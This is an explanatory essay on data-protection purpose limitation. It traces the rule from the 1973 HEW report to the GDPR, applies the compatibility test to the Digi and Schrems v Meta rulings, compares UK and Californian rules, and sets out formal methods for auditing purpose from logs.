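# Regulating data uses that cannot be told apart at the point of collection

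## Purpose limitation and the problem of identical collection

Purpose limitation is a rule of data protection law that requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. When a customer types a phone number into a form on a shopping site, the shop may want it to text a login code, which makes the account harder to steal, or to find the customer on a social network and show advertisements there. The law may allow one use and forbid the other, but in both cases the browser sends the same request and the shop's server stores the same digits in the same database column.

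A message typed to a chatbot raises the same difficulty. The company needs the text to generate a reply, but it may also scan it for abuse, such as attempted fraud, and keep it to train a later model. It may use the same stored copy for all three purposes. The user sends one message and sees one reply whichever of these uses occur.

A company may hide its real purpose when it collects data, or it may find a new purpose later. For example, a security team might ask for phone numbers in good faith, and a year later the advertising team might discover them and use them for advertising. Even a perfect record of what everyone intended on the day of collection would not reveal this misuse, because nobody had thought of it yet. The rule therefore has to govern later uses of the data, and enforcers need evidence from after collection too.

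### The people and the operations

Most of the vocabulary comes from Article 4 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). Personal data are "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", which in practice means a living person. The information need not be secret or embarrassing. A phone number counts, and so does a chat message if the company can tie it to an account. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, here the shop. A processor handles data on the controller's instructions, as a messaging firm would if the shop paid it to send out login codes. A data protection authority, which the GDPR calls a "supervisory authority", is the independent public body that supervises and enforces the law.

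In the regulation, "processing" means anything an organisation does with data, from collection to destruction. Three of these operations need to be distinguished. Collection happens when the shop receives the number. Use happens when the shop does something with it, such as texting a code or selecting customers for a sales campaign. Disclosure happens when the shop passes the number to somebody else, such as an advertising network that compares it with its own users' numbers. The customer takes part in the collection and the network takes part in the disclosure, so each has some direct knowledge of what happened, but use can take place entirely on the shop's own machines without involving any outsider.

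### How the rule developed

In 1973, an advisory committee led by Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation set out an early version of purpose limitation in *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a report for the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. The committee was worried about computerised files in government and business. One of its five principles was that people must be able to stop an organisation that obtained information about them for one purpose from using it for another without their consent.

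Two of the committee's more detailed safeguards still look well chosen. It measured permitted use by the stated purposes "as reasonably understood by the individual", so an organisation could not justify a use through a strained reading of its own form. It also wanted every organisation with such a system to keep a "complete and accurate record of every access to and use made" of the data, including who had received access, which suggests that it did not think stating a purpose would be enough to ensure compliance.

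European governments were moving in the same direction. In its *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, traces purpose limitation in Europe to a resolution of September 1973. In that resolution the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opposed using stored information for new purposes without "appropriate authorisation".

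The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, then set a deadline for specifying purposes. Under its non-binding *Guidelines governing the protection of privacy and transborder flows of personal data* (1980), a controller should do so "not later than at the time of data collection". Later uses should serve those purposes or others "not incompatible" with them, and the controller should specify the new purpose each time the purpose changes. A separate paragraph extends the limit to disclosure and allows exceptions for consent and legal authority. The OECD (2013) left both paragraphs unchanged when it revised the guidelines.

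A binding treaty followed within months, but it tied purpose to storage rather than collection. The Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing* (1981), known as Convention 108, requires that data be "stored for specified and legitimate purposes". According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981), collecting information mostly fell outside the treaty's notion of processing, apart from a duty to obtain data fairly and some rules on transfers across borders. The experts who drafted the treaty did rule out storing data for undefined purposes. The modernised treaty, *Convention 108+*, replaces "stored" with "collected".

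The European Union's *Directive 95/46/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1995) had already tied the purpose to collection. It also required the purpose to be "explicit" and applied the rule to both companies and public bodies. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law, makes clear that the controller must determine its purposes when it collects the data. The GDPR replaced the directive and kept the wording almost unchanged.

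### Two duties in one sentence

Most of the later argument depends on Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The controller must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must then ensure that the data are "not further processed in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes".

The Article 29 Working Party considers a purpose specified if the controller has defined it closely enough to show what processing it covers, and explicit if the controller has expressed it clearly rather than hidden it. To be legitimate, a purpose must comply with data protection law and with other legal principles, such as non-discrimination. An authority can check a fair amount of this by reading what the controller has written. If a shop's form gives "business purposes" as the reason for collecting phone numbers, the authority can see that the purpose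 is too vague without inspecting the shop's databases.

The duty not to depart from the original purpose is harder to police, because a breach is always a mismatch between a purpose fixed on one date and an act on a later one. At the moment of collection, an observer can see at most a statement of the purpose. The duty also allows some new purposes. A controller may move to one that is close enough to the original, which lawyers decide by a compatibility test, and Article 5 itself treats archiving in the public interest, research and statistics as compatible if the controller applies safeguards.

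A controller may also state one purpose and pursue another, so the Working Party warned against always trusting the presented purpose "as the actual and effective one". It added that other duties, such as collecting only relevant data, must be judged against the controller's real purpose. This is legally sound, but it makes the authority's task harder, because an investigator who doubts the stated purpose has to establish the real one before applying the rest of the rules.

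The directive made the controller responsible for ensuring compliance. Article 5(2) of the GDPR helps somewhat by also requiring the controller to be able to "demonstrate compliance". A shop under investigation therefore cannot just wait for the authority to prove what happened to the phone numbers. It must produce some evidence, although much of this will be the shop's own account of what it did.

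The United Kingdom kept a copy of the EU regulation after leaving the EU and has since amended this sentence. Any further processing is now judged against "the purposes for which the controller collected the data", whether the controller got the data from the person concerned or from somewhere else. On its face, a company that obtains data from a third party is therefore bound by its own purpose in obtaining them, not by the purpose of whoever gathered them first.

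### The American route: broken promises

The United States had the 1973 principles first but applied them more narrowly than Europe did. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) dates the divergence to the 1970s. Congress imposed the principles in earnest only on the federal government, through the Privacy Act of 1974, and on credit reporting, while Europe extended them to business in general. Many American uses of data were left to the general consumer protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

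Those powers rest on a statute that prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The FTC uses the ban on deception to police promises about data. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a company's statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices.

In the phone number example, the form tells customers that the number will protect their accounts, but the shop then uses it to target advertisements at them. The statement misled customers, and it probably mattered, because some would have withheld their number had they known. The FTC has to show only that the shop misled customers about what it would do, not that advertising is a bad use of a phone number. The FTC brought a similar case against Twitter in 2022.

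Deception law holds the shop to whatever it chose to tell people, which can resemble purpose limitation, but the GDPR obliges the shop to name a purpose in the first place. A company that writes a privacy policy broad enough to cover advertising, and does not contradict it on the form, faces much less risk from a deception charge, while the same breadth could itself breach the GDPR. The FTC can still argue that an omission misled people or that a practice was unfair, and California and other states have since passed general privacy laws of their own.

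The two systems require much the same proof. The promise is easy to establish because the company published it, but whether the company kept it depends on what it did with the number afterwards.

### Rules that can be checked at collection

Other rules about data are far easier to check. If a law forbade shops to ask for a customer's religion, an inspector, a journalist or a customer could look for the question on the form. If it was there, the shop would have broken the law, whatever it meant to do with the answers. An inspector can also see whether a form displays a required notice or asks for consent. Article 8 of the 1995 directive, a rule about types of data, required member states to prohibit the processing of data revealing, among other things, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade-union membership, and of data about health or sex life.

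The Council of Europe's commentary on Convention 108 gives the main reason legislators did not rely on bans of this kind throughout. The risk to people generally depends on the context in which someone uses the data, and only exceptionally on the contents. For example, a company can use the same phone number to protect a customer's account or to send unwanted marketing, and a ban on collecting the number would prevent both uses.

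Even a ban on a type of data does not fully avoid the problem of purpose. The directive lifted its prohibition where a health professional bound by secrecy needed the data for diagnosis or treatment, so an inspector who finds a question about illness on a form must still ask what it is for. A company can also get around a ban by inferring a sensitive fact instead of asking for it. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) cites research that inferred political convictions, sexual preferences and personality traits from material such as film ratings and social media activity.

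Data minimisation, the GDPR's rule that controllers keep to the data necessary for their purposes, solves only part of the problem. It bars a shop from demanding a birth certificate from someone buying shoes, but it allows a service to collect a phone number for security, because login codes sent by text require one. Once the number is in the database, the advertising team can access it too.

Biega and Finck quote several critics who hold that large-scale data analysis depends on reusing data for purposes nobody foresaw, and that purpose limitation will have to go. Others argue that, with data now generated everywhere, the law should concentrate on use and worry less about collection. Biega and Finck reject the claim that the principle is obsolete, partly because experiments show that many systems gain less and less from each additional batch of data, but they list insufficient enforcement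 among the main practical obstacles. Regulating use alone would make enforcement harder, because it would remove the part of the law that an outsider can check by reading a form and leave the part that depends on knowing what happened inside the company.

European legislators knew that most checks would come after processing had begun. The directive required controllers to notify the authority of their purposes, subject to exemptions, but its recitals describe "ex post facto verification" as generally sufficient, with advance checks only for a very limited amount of especially risky processing. In a report for the EU's network and information security agency, Danezis, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2014) doubted that authorities could do this verification. They wrote that people had little control over their data after handing them over, that penalties usually came only after the harm, and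 that Europe's data protection authorities lacked the capacity to monitor processing systematically. The GDPR has since brought much larger fines, but an authority can fine a company for misusing a phone number only if it discovers the misuse.

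## When a new use counts as compatible with the old one

Suppose an online shop records what each customer buys, along with the time, price, payment card and delivery address, so that it can take payment, deliver the goods and handle returns. Two years later, it wants to search these records for signs of fraud, such as a run of expensive orders on stolen cards. It also wants to sell them to an insurer, which would use them to set individual customers' premiums. The GDPR doesn't ban either use by name, but it allows each only if the new purpose is compatible with the original one, the customers consent, or a suitable law permits it.

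### How precisely the shop must state its purpose

A new use is compared with the purpose the shop stated when it collected the records, so that purpose must be specific. The Article 29 Working Party listed "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" as examples that are usually too vague. "Improving our services" is also too vague, because the shop could use it to justify fraud checks, product recommendations, individual prices or almost anything else it expected to help the business, and nobody could say which later use would break the rule.

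How much detail a stated purpose needs depends on the setting. In the Working Party's examples, a boutique that posts a yearly catalogue to 200 customers can say so in a sentence, while a large web retailer that profiles its customers must explain how and by what criteria. A longer text is not always better, because lawyers may fill it with disclaimers. The Working Party also considered a bank whose general terms mention preventing "fraud and abuse of the financial system". It thought this use might well be compatible with providing bank services, but found the wording too general to be a useful specification.

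Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, doubt that "machine learning" is specific enough to be a purpose, because the term does not let people foresee what a company will do with their data. In one of their examples, a seller collects addresses for delivery and later uses the same data fields to train a system that recommends products, which changes the purpose.

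### The five factors

Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors that a controller must consider before using personal data for a new purpose. The list is open-ended and doesn't assign weights to the factors.

The first factor is any link between the two purposes. If someone orders with a stolen card, the shop may lose both the goods and the money, so checking for fraud is closely linked to taking payment. Setting an insurance premium plays no part in selling or delivering the goods. The Working Party looks at the substance of the link, not at how similarly the purposes are worded. It expects a more thorough analysis the further apart the purposes are.

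The second is the context of collection, especially the relationship between the customer and the shop. A recital adds that the customer's reasonable expectations matter. People who pay by card probably expect some check for stolen cards, but few would expect buying a case of wine to affect the price of their life insurance. The Working Party would also ask how easily customers could have shopped elsewhere and whether the shop had promised confidentiality. It would not rely on small print.

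The third factor is the nature of the data, in particular whether they concern matters such as health or criminal convictions. The shop would use the same records for both ideas but draw different inferences from them. The Working Party discusses a supermarket that searches its loyalty-card records for customers who buy a lot of alcohol or fatty food, then sends them health advice. One bar of chocolate reveals little, but a label such as "high-risk individual" is sensitive, and the Working Party leaned towards finding this use incompatible even though the leaflets were meant to help. An insurer would want the shop's records to make this kind of inference, whereas a fraud check can mostly work from amounts, dates and addresses.

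The fourth factor is the possible effects on the people concerned. A fraud check may cancel an honest customer's order, and the harm grows if the shop closes the account or passes the name to other shops. The check also protects people whose cards have been stolen, and such good effects count too. For example, the Working Party thought a public vehicle registry could probably give a manufacturer the addresses of owners of a dangerously faulty car, under a contract that forbids marketing. The insurer's customers may pay more or fail to get cover, and may never learn that old shopping records were the reason.

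The last factor is safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes. The shop could pseudonymise the records its fraud team sees, delete the results after a set period and have a person review each flagged order. Pseudonymisation would do little to protect customers from the insurer, because somebody must match each record to a policyholder before it can affect a premium.

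Fraud detection therefore probably passes and individual insurance pricing probably fails. The fraud detection result is less secure than it looks, because the shop could gradually turn its fraud score into a general rating of customers and use it to refuse returns or credit. That use would be closer to the insurance case, even though the shop had collected nothing new. The shop also makes the first assessment itself, based on the use it says it intends.

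Biega and Finck suggest a way to measure compatibility when a company collects data to improve a service. In their example, an outdoor shop collects product ratings to recommend hiking gear, and the same ratings also improve its recommendations of hiking clothes. If both kinds of recommendation improve together, the shop could argue that the purposes are compatible. This measure may capture part of the link between the purposes, but it leaves out the customer's expectations and the consequences of the new use. Purchase records might be valuable to an insurer because they predict claims very well, but that would not make their sale any more acceptable to the customer.

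The shop could still ask its customers to agree to the sale. The European Commission's 2012 draft of the GDPR would also have allowed an incompatible use on almost any new legal ground, including a contract. The Working Party objected that this would make the rule meaningless. The final text allows an incompatible use only with consent or under a law that is necessary and proportionate to protect certain important interests.

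But consent has to be real. In one example, the Working Party accepted a new use by a tour operator who asks eight trekkers whether he may put their holiday photographs on his website and uses only the pictures of those who agree. In another, a photo-sharing site announces that users who do not remove their pictures within 30 days will have agreed to any use of them, and the Working Party thought this form of consent unlikely to be enough. Biega and Finck doubt that companies running complex online services can often meet the conditions for valid consent, since most users do not understand what happens to their data.

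### Digi and the forgotten copy

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) applied the five factors in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022). After a server failure in April 2018, Digi, a large Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It corrected the fault but did not delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker, someone who looks for security flaws to report them, accessed data on about 322,000 people and sent Digi a line from the test database as proof. Digi deleted the database and reported the breach. The Hungarian authority fined it 100 million forints, about €248,000, for breaching purpose limitation and the rule on how long a controller may keep data.

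Digi said that the copy was meant to keep subscribers' data accessible until the errors were fixed, which would mean that the purpose had never changed and the compatibility test did not apply. The authority said that testing and fixing errors was a separate purpose. The CJEU used the authority's description, which matched the Hungarian court's account of the facts. It still found a specific link with the original purpose, because errors in the database could disrupt the service that customers had paid for. It thought that customers would expect such a use, and it saw no sign that the data were sensitive or that the testing itself had harmed anyone. It left the Hungarian court to confirm this.

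The ruling went against Digi on storage. A controller must be able to show that it keeps identifiable data only for as long as the purpose requires, and Digi's explanation that it had overlooked the copy was irrelevant. The shop's fraud team could probably copy a year of orders to build and test a detector, but it would have to delete the copy when it had finished. Digi's database did not change when it was no longer needed, so an inspector who examined only its contents could not have told that keeping it had become unlawful.

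### Schrems v Meta and the limits of an advertising purpose

Requiring compatibility offers little protection if the original purpose is very broad. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, brought a case that tested this. In 2018 Meta introduced new terms that people in the EU had to accept to use Facebook, and Schrems accepted them. According to SCL's *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by Max Schrems* (2024), he said he then regularly received advertisements aimed at gay people and invitations to related events.

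In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-446/21* (2024), the CJEU ruled that a social network may not use all the data it has gathered about a person to target advertisements without limits based on the data's age or type. Data minimisation therefore limits the use of data for advertising even when the company has openly stated that purpose. The Court also held that Schrems's public remark about his sexual orientation at a panel discussion did not entitle the company to use other data about his sexual orientation, gathered outside the platform, for advertising.

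Katharine Raabe-Stuppnig, who represented the winning side as Schrems's lawyer, predicted in Fortune (2024) that Meta could now use only "a small part" of its data pool for advertising, even if users consent. The Court did not set a number of months or list the usable data, so national courts and authorities must still decide how much is too much. The ruling does establish that a company cannot settle that question just by pointing to the word "advertising" in its terms.

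### Research and statistics

The GDPR favours research, statistics and public-interest archiving as new uses partly for practical reasons. Statistics offices have long worked from records others collected for another purpose, and researchers often cannot say in advance what they will need.

The Working Party said that the similar provision in the 1995 directive was not a general licence. The main safeguard it proposed was functional separation, which means nobody may use the research data to make decisions about the individuals in them. It said researchers should use fully anonymous data if they can, coded or partly anonymous data if they cannot, and names only if the research would otherwise fail.

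Commercial work can also qualify as statistics or scientific research. The Working Party included market research under statistics, and the GDPR's recitals include privately funded work under scientific research. Biega and Finck think this makes it hard to tell research from other work inside a technology company. At Google, for instance, research scientists sit in engineering teams and many of them develop products, so you can't tell from a job title whether a particular analysis is research.

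The recitals are clearer about statistics. The result must be aggregate data, and nobody may use it to support decisions about a particular person. Biega and Finck explain that a company is producing statistics when it estimates how many customers will leave next year, but not when it predicts that one customer will leave and offers that person a discount. They add that training a model on many people's data might count as statistics even if applying the model to one person does not, although some recommendation systems use the same data to do both at once. The Commission has since proposed separate rules for AI training.

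The insurer might try to use this route by asking the shop only for a table showing how claims vary with shopping habits. The table could be a lawful statistical product. But if the insurer then used the table to set a customer's premium from their shopping habits, it would be making a decision about a particular person, and the favourable treatment would no longer apply.

### The British list and the Californian test

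The United Kingdom has kept a similar set of factors but added a list of uses that count as compatible automatically. According to Clifford Chance's *What you need to know about the Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025), the list includes public security, detecting or preventing crime, safeguarding vulnerable people, collecting tax and complying with a legal obligation. A government minister may change the list. RPC's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 commencement update* reports that most of the Act's remaining data protection provisions took effect on 5 February 2026.

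A British shop that needs its purchase records to detect card fraud can skip the five factors, because detecting crime is on the list. Insurance pricing is not, so the shop would have to go through the factors before using the records for that. The list saves argument in easy cases, but it also gives a shop a reason to describe a customer-rating scheme as crime prevention if it can. An authority would then have to find out whether the scheme was necessary for that purpose.

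Two limits reduce the risk. First, if the shop originally relied on consent, it can use the list only if it could not reasonably be expected to ask for consent again. Freeths' *Purpose limitation reimagined*, a law firm's commentary on the British regulator's 2026 guidance, warns that companies may not freely reuse loyalty-scheme data built on consent. Second, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, even a compatible use is unlawful unless the controller has a legal basis, meaning one of the permitted grounds for using personal data, such as consent or the performance of a contract. The GDPR's recitals are more generous and let a compatible use rely on the legal basis that covered the original collection.

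California's privacy regulations, in force since 2023, start from what the consumer would reasonably expect. Those expectations depend on the consumer's relationship with the business, the kind and amount of information, how the business obtained it, how clear and prominent its disclosures were, and how obvious it was that other companies would be involved. A business may also use the data for another disclosed purpose if it is linked strongly enough to those expectations. The regulations' example of a strong link is repairing errors in a service the consumer requested, which is close to the facts of Digi. Their example of a weak link is using data from a cloud storage service to develop unrelated facial recognition. The use must also be reasonably necessary and proportionate, and a business whose use fails the test needs consent.

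In California, the shop's fraud check would probably pass and the sale to the insurer would probably fail, so all three systems give the same answers on these facts. But California's test relies most on expectations, and Biega and Finck point out two weaknesses in that standard. Most people know little about what companies do with data, and their expectations change as practices spread. If enough shops sold purchase records to insurers, customers might come to expect it.

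### Whether careful wording is enough

Biega and Finck conclude from the guidance on vague purposes that purpose specification is largely procedural. A streaming company that collects viewing data for "improving user experience" has not specified its purpose. If it writes "provide personalized video recommendations" instead, it very likely has, although it does the same thing with the same data. As long as the purpose is legitimate, they argue, the requirement governs the wording and hardly restricts the use. They also note that a company may list purposes it does not yet pursue, so that it can pursue them later.

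In the worked case, the shop could even have told customers on the day it opened that it would supply their purchase records to named insurers for setting individual premiums. That purpose would be specific and explicit, and the compatibility test would not apply to the sale, because the CJEU held in Digi that the test applies only when the new purpose differs from the original one.

Yet Biega and Finck want to revive purpose limitation, mostly for reasons other than the value of writing down a purpose. They say that specifying a purpose makes controllers think before they collect data, which is a modest benefit. They consider the compatible use requirement a much stronger constraint. Under it, a company that collects an address for billing cannot use it to tailor recommendations by location. Data minimisation also requires a stated purpose, against which to judge what data is needed. In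 their example, an online shop that asks for a full date of birth to recommend products is collecting irrelevant data, unless it bases its recommendations on astrology. A dishonest shop could claim to do so, but it would still have to show that it needed each item of data for that purpose.

The two rulings support this defence. Meta had stated an advertising purpose and its users had accepted its terms, but the Court still limited which data it could use and for how long. In Digi, the Court did not adopt the company's description of its purpose, and it held that the purpose determined when the company had to delete the data. The Working Party had also insisted that careful drafting by a controller's lawyers cannot make a misleading purpose legitimate.

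The shop could still name insurance pricing as a purpose at the outset. It would need a legal basis for the sale, though, and it could not hand over every purchase a customer had ever made. Biega and Finck's criticism therefore holds in a narrower form. Careful wording can get almost any legitimate purpose past the specification test, but it does not give the company unlimited data or unlimited time to use it.

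Even these limits depend on someone finding out what the company does. The Digi case began because a hacker reported the flaw, and Schrems could see the advertisements Facebook showed him. A customer whose premium rose would have no such clue. Biega and Finck found "virtually no means of checking" whether companies' practices match their published purposes.

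## What can be inferred about purpose from observed behaviour

Even a complete record of what a company did with its data would not include its reasons, but sometimes the actions alone rule out every innocent explanation. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), Tschantz, Datta and Wing worked out when this happens. They had already set out the same approach in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011).

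They wanted to help auditors enforce two kinds of rules about purpose. HIPAA, the US law on health information, lets hospitals use a patient's records only for certain purposes, such as treatment and billing. In its email policy, Yahoo promised not to use stored messages for marketing. An auditor can't apply either rule without deciding what an action was for, and earlier methods of enforcing such rules with software relied on someone's intuition to decide this.

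### What it means to act for a purpose

Tschantz and colleagues count an action as being for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan for achieving that purpose, even if the plan fails. A doctor who sends an X-ray to a specialist to get a diagnosis is acting for the purpose of treatment even if the specialist finds nothing. The action also does not have to be the only way to reach the goal, so sending the X-ray still counts as being for treatment if the doctor could have ordered an MRI scan instead.

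The action must contribute something to the purpose. It is redundant if the doctor could drop it, leave the rest of the plan unchanged and do just as well. If the X-ray plainly shows a broken bone and a second opinion would add nothing, treatment can't be the reason for sending the X-ray to a specialist.

One study tested whether people judge purpose by a person's plan by asking 187 participants about a hospital case worker. The hospital's policy allowed staff to share a patient's record with an outside specialist only to treat the patient. When the worker shared the record for treatment but the treatment failed, 95% of participants thought the worker had obeyed the policy. When the worker wanted only to cut costs and the specialist happened to treat the patient successfully, 71% thought the worker had broken it and 24% thought not. Most people therefore seem to judge purpose by the plan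 rather than the result, although describing the plan in the questionnaire may have encouraged this. An auditor gets no such description and has to infer purpose from what the person did.

### A doctor and an X-ray

In the paper's main example, a hospital doctor also owns a private practice that tests X-rays for bone damage. The doctor X-rays a patient and sends the image to the practice. The doctor says this was to reach a diagnosis, which HIPAA allows, but the referral also earns the practice money.

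To find out what a doctor interested only in treatment would do, the auditor builds a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of someone making a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. The model lists the states the doctor might be in and the actions available in each. It gives the probability that an action will lead from one state to another, and a reward for each action that measures how well it serves treatment. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards worth less.

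Taking the X-ray brings no reward in itself, but a diagnosis earns a reward of 12. The X-ray has a 0.9 chance of being clear enough for a diagnosis. If it is unclear, the practice's test has a 0.8 chance of making a diagnosis possible, and otherwise nobody reaches one. Tschantz and colleagues do not specify the discount factor, so this example uses 0.9.

The auditor can then work backwards from the end. The value of a state is the best total that the doctor can expect from that point on:

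V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, γ is the discount factor, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum covers every state that might come next.

If the X-ray is clear, the doctor can diagnose at once, which is worth 12. Sending it to the practice first would delay the diagnosis by a step and reduce its value to 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. If the X-ray is unclear, sending it is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64, and doing nothing is worth 0. A doctor who cares only about treatment will therefore take the X-ray, send it to the practice only if it is unclear, and diagnose when possible. At the outset, this plan is worth about 10.5.

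Discounting penalises a pointless action only while there is still a reward to come. After the diagnosis, the doctor could keep sending the X-ray to the practice forever without lowering the total reward. The model therefore includes an action called Stop, which earns nothing, and the auditor rejects any plan that continues when stopping would earn as much.

### What a log can prove

The auditor compares the log with every sequence of events that an optimal, non-redundant plan for the allowed purpose could produce. If none fits, the doctor was not acting only for that purpose and has broken the rule. If at least one fits, the auditor cannot tell from the log whether the doctor broke it.

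Suppose the log records that the X-ray was clear, but the doctor sent it to the practice anyway and then made a diagnosis. No optimal plan for treatment includes that referral, so the auditor can use the log to prove a violation. Now suppose the X-ray was unclear, the doctor sent it to the practice, the test worked and the doctor made a diagnosis. A doctor planning only for treatment would have done the same, so the auditor can't show a violation.

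The doctor may still have acted for profit. Tschantz and colleagues model this by replacing the treatment rewards with profit rewards, and state that the same plan is optimal for both purposes. The figures in both papers do not support this. They give a reward of 9 for every referral and nothing for a diagnosis, so a doctor interested only in profit would also refer clear X-rays and skip the diagnosis.

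A small change fixes the example. Suppose the insurer pays 9 for referring an unclear X-ray and nothing for referring a clear one, and the doctor also gets a fee of 1 for each diagnosis. With a clear X-ray, diagnosing immediately is worth 1, while referring first is worth only 0.9. With an unclear X-ray, referring is worth 9 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 9.72. The greedy doctor now does the same as the conscientious doctor in every state, so no one could tell them apart even from a perfect log.

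The two logs also show the same actions by the doctor, who takes the X-ray, sends it and makes a diagnosis. They differ only in how clear the X-ray is. If the hospital recorded what the doctor did but not what the X-ray showed, the auditor would have to allow for both possibilities, and the unjustified referral would go unpunished as well.

When a company promises not to use data for marketing, as Yahoo did, an auditor can conclude that it kept the promise if no marketing plan could have produced the logged actions. Otherwise, the auditor can't tell. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that auditors concentrate on actions that the forbidden purpose would explain but no allowed purpose would.

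They consider it "practically impossible" to prove that somebody acted only for an allowed purpose, but they think this matters little, because at worst the person is doing the right things for the wrong reasons. That is reasonable for the doctor, whose patient gets the same care either way. It is less reassuring for a shop that collects phone numbers to advertise, because the shop may act just like an honest one until later. The argument works only if the log covers everything the shop does with the numbers.

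### Where the model can mislead

A proof of this kind depends on the accuracy of the auditor's model. The example assumes that a second opinion can't improve on the doctor's reading of a clear X-ray. If it could raise the value of the diagnosis from 12 to more than about 13.3, sending the clear X-ray would become the best plan, because the discounted reward would then exceed 12. The same log would then no longer be proof of a violation. People also plan imperfectly. A doctor who refers a clear X-ray because he is tired leaves the same record as one who does it out of greed, and Tschantz and colleagues accept that their standard is unrealistically high for people.

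They had more trouble with people who have several purposes at once. Their 2011 report describes a traveller from Philadelphia who has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture in Washington. Driving is cheaper, and the traveller would have driven to either event alone, but only flying leaves time for both. The conference could therefore refuse to pay for the flight to Washington on the ground that it was not only for the lecture, and the employer has even less reason to pay. They did not find a definition that settles such cases. A company that wants phone numbers for both security and advertising raises the same difficulty, and such companies are probably more common than those with a single hidden motive.

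Tschantz and colleagues think organisations can be right to ban conflicts of interest, even if this reduces efficiency, because hidden motives are hard to expose. A hospital might forbid doctors to refer patients to their own practices, or require a second opinion before they do so. An auditor can check compliance with such a rule without investigating anyone's motives.

The model can also help in writing rules of this sort. The 2012 paper examines when a doctor should read the records of patients in a regional database that doctors may use only for treatment. In simulations where the doctor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing a given patient next, reading that patient's record made sense only if it improved the patient's treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying medical literature would. Based on this result, the database's managers could instruct doctors not to open a record without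 some reason to expect the patient.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Many logs will fit an allowed purpose, and the audit rule then does not help an investigator decide whom to look at next. It tests only whether a purpose could explain the actions, not how likely it is to be the real one. To estimate that likelihood, the investigator can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence. The investigator multiplies the initial odds of misuse by how many times more likely the evidence is under the forbidden use than under the allowed one.

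Suppose 1,000 shops ask customers for a phone number to send login codes, and 50 of them also secretly use it for advertising. All 1,000 use the same form, so an investigator who studies a shop's form will still put the chance that the shop is misusing the number at 5%.

The investigator then signs up at each shop with a different new phone number and waits to see whether advertisers start to use it. Suppose they do for half of the 50 misusing shops and for 1% of the 950 honest ones, perhaps because a thief has stolen the honest shops' data. Advertisers are then 50 times more likely to use a number given to a misusing shop than one given to an honest shop. The test would flag about 25 misusing shops and 9 or 10 honest ones, so a flagged shop has about a 72% chance of being guilty. That is a good reason to inspect the shop but not to fine it, since more than a quarter of the flagged shops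 are innocent. A second, independent piece of evidence just as strong would raise the chance of guilt above 99%. A shop that was not flagged would still have a 2.6% chance of misusing numbers, so a clean result is only modest reassurance.

The investigator made progress by looking at a later stage, where honest and dishonest shops behave differently. Auditors can look for such differences in logs of who opened which records, and outsiders can look for them in the advertisements people receive. Sometimes the difference is visible only across many decisions. In the X-ray example, about 10 in every 100 X-rays should be unclear. If a doctor classed 40 in 100 as unclear, an auditor would have grounds to look at the images, even though each referral alone would fit a plan for treatment.

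In *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing compare what a company did with what it would have done without the forbidden information. *Formalizing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, a one-page summary of their work, gives the example of a website that promises not to use gender for marketing. One of its advertisements works best on women, another works best on men, and a third works fairly well on both. A site that ignored gender would show everyone the third advertisement, so showing either of the others reveals a violation. Showing the third reveals no violation, but a site that knew it was being observed could show it just to appear compliant.

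### Whether to limit collection or police use

If collection reveals so little about purpose, a legislature could focus on regulating how companies use data, or it could limit how much they collect. Advisers to the US government and their critics argued over these two approaches in 2014.

The first recommendation of *Big Data and Privacy* (2014), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), was that policy should pay more attention to the actual uses of big data and less to its collection and analysis. PCAST used "actual uses" to mean specific events that can harm a person or a group.

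One reason PCAST doubted limits on collection was that nobody can reliably tell at the time of collection which data are sensitive. The White House (2014), introducing the report, described this as increasingly hard, and PCAST pointed out that future algorithms may find information in data that nobody can extract today. PCAST also had little faith in consent. Landau (2015), in *Science*, quotes its remark that people read privacy notices "only in some fantasy world". Landau also cites an estimate that the average reader would need 244 hours to read the policies of every website she visited in a year, and adds that notices make little sense when companies collect many small pieces of information. Limits on collection might also sacrifice the benefits of data. In a passage quoted by Banking Exchange, PCAST doubted that they would be "a broadly applicable or scalable strategy" and warned that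 they might inhibit economic growth.

*White House Big Data Report Released Today* (Freeman, 2014) reports that the working group behind the report included Craig Mundie of Microsoft and Eric Schmidt of Google. Both companies stood to lose from strict limits on collection, although that does not make the argument wrong.

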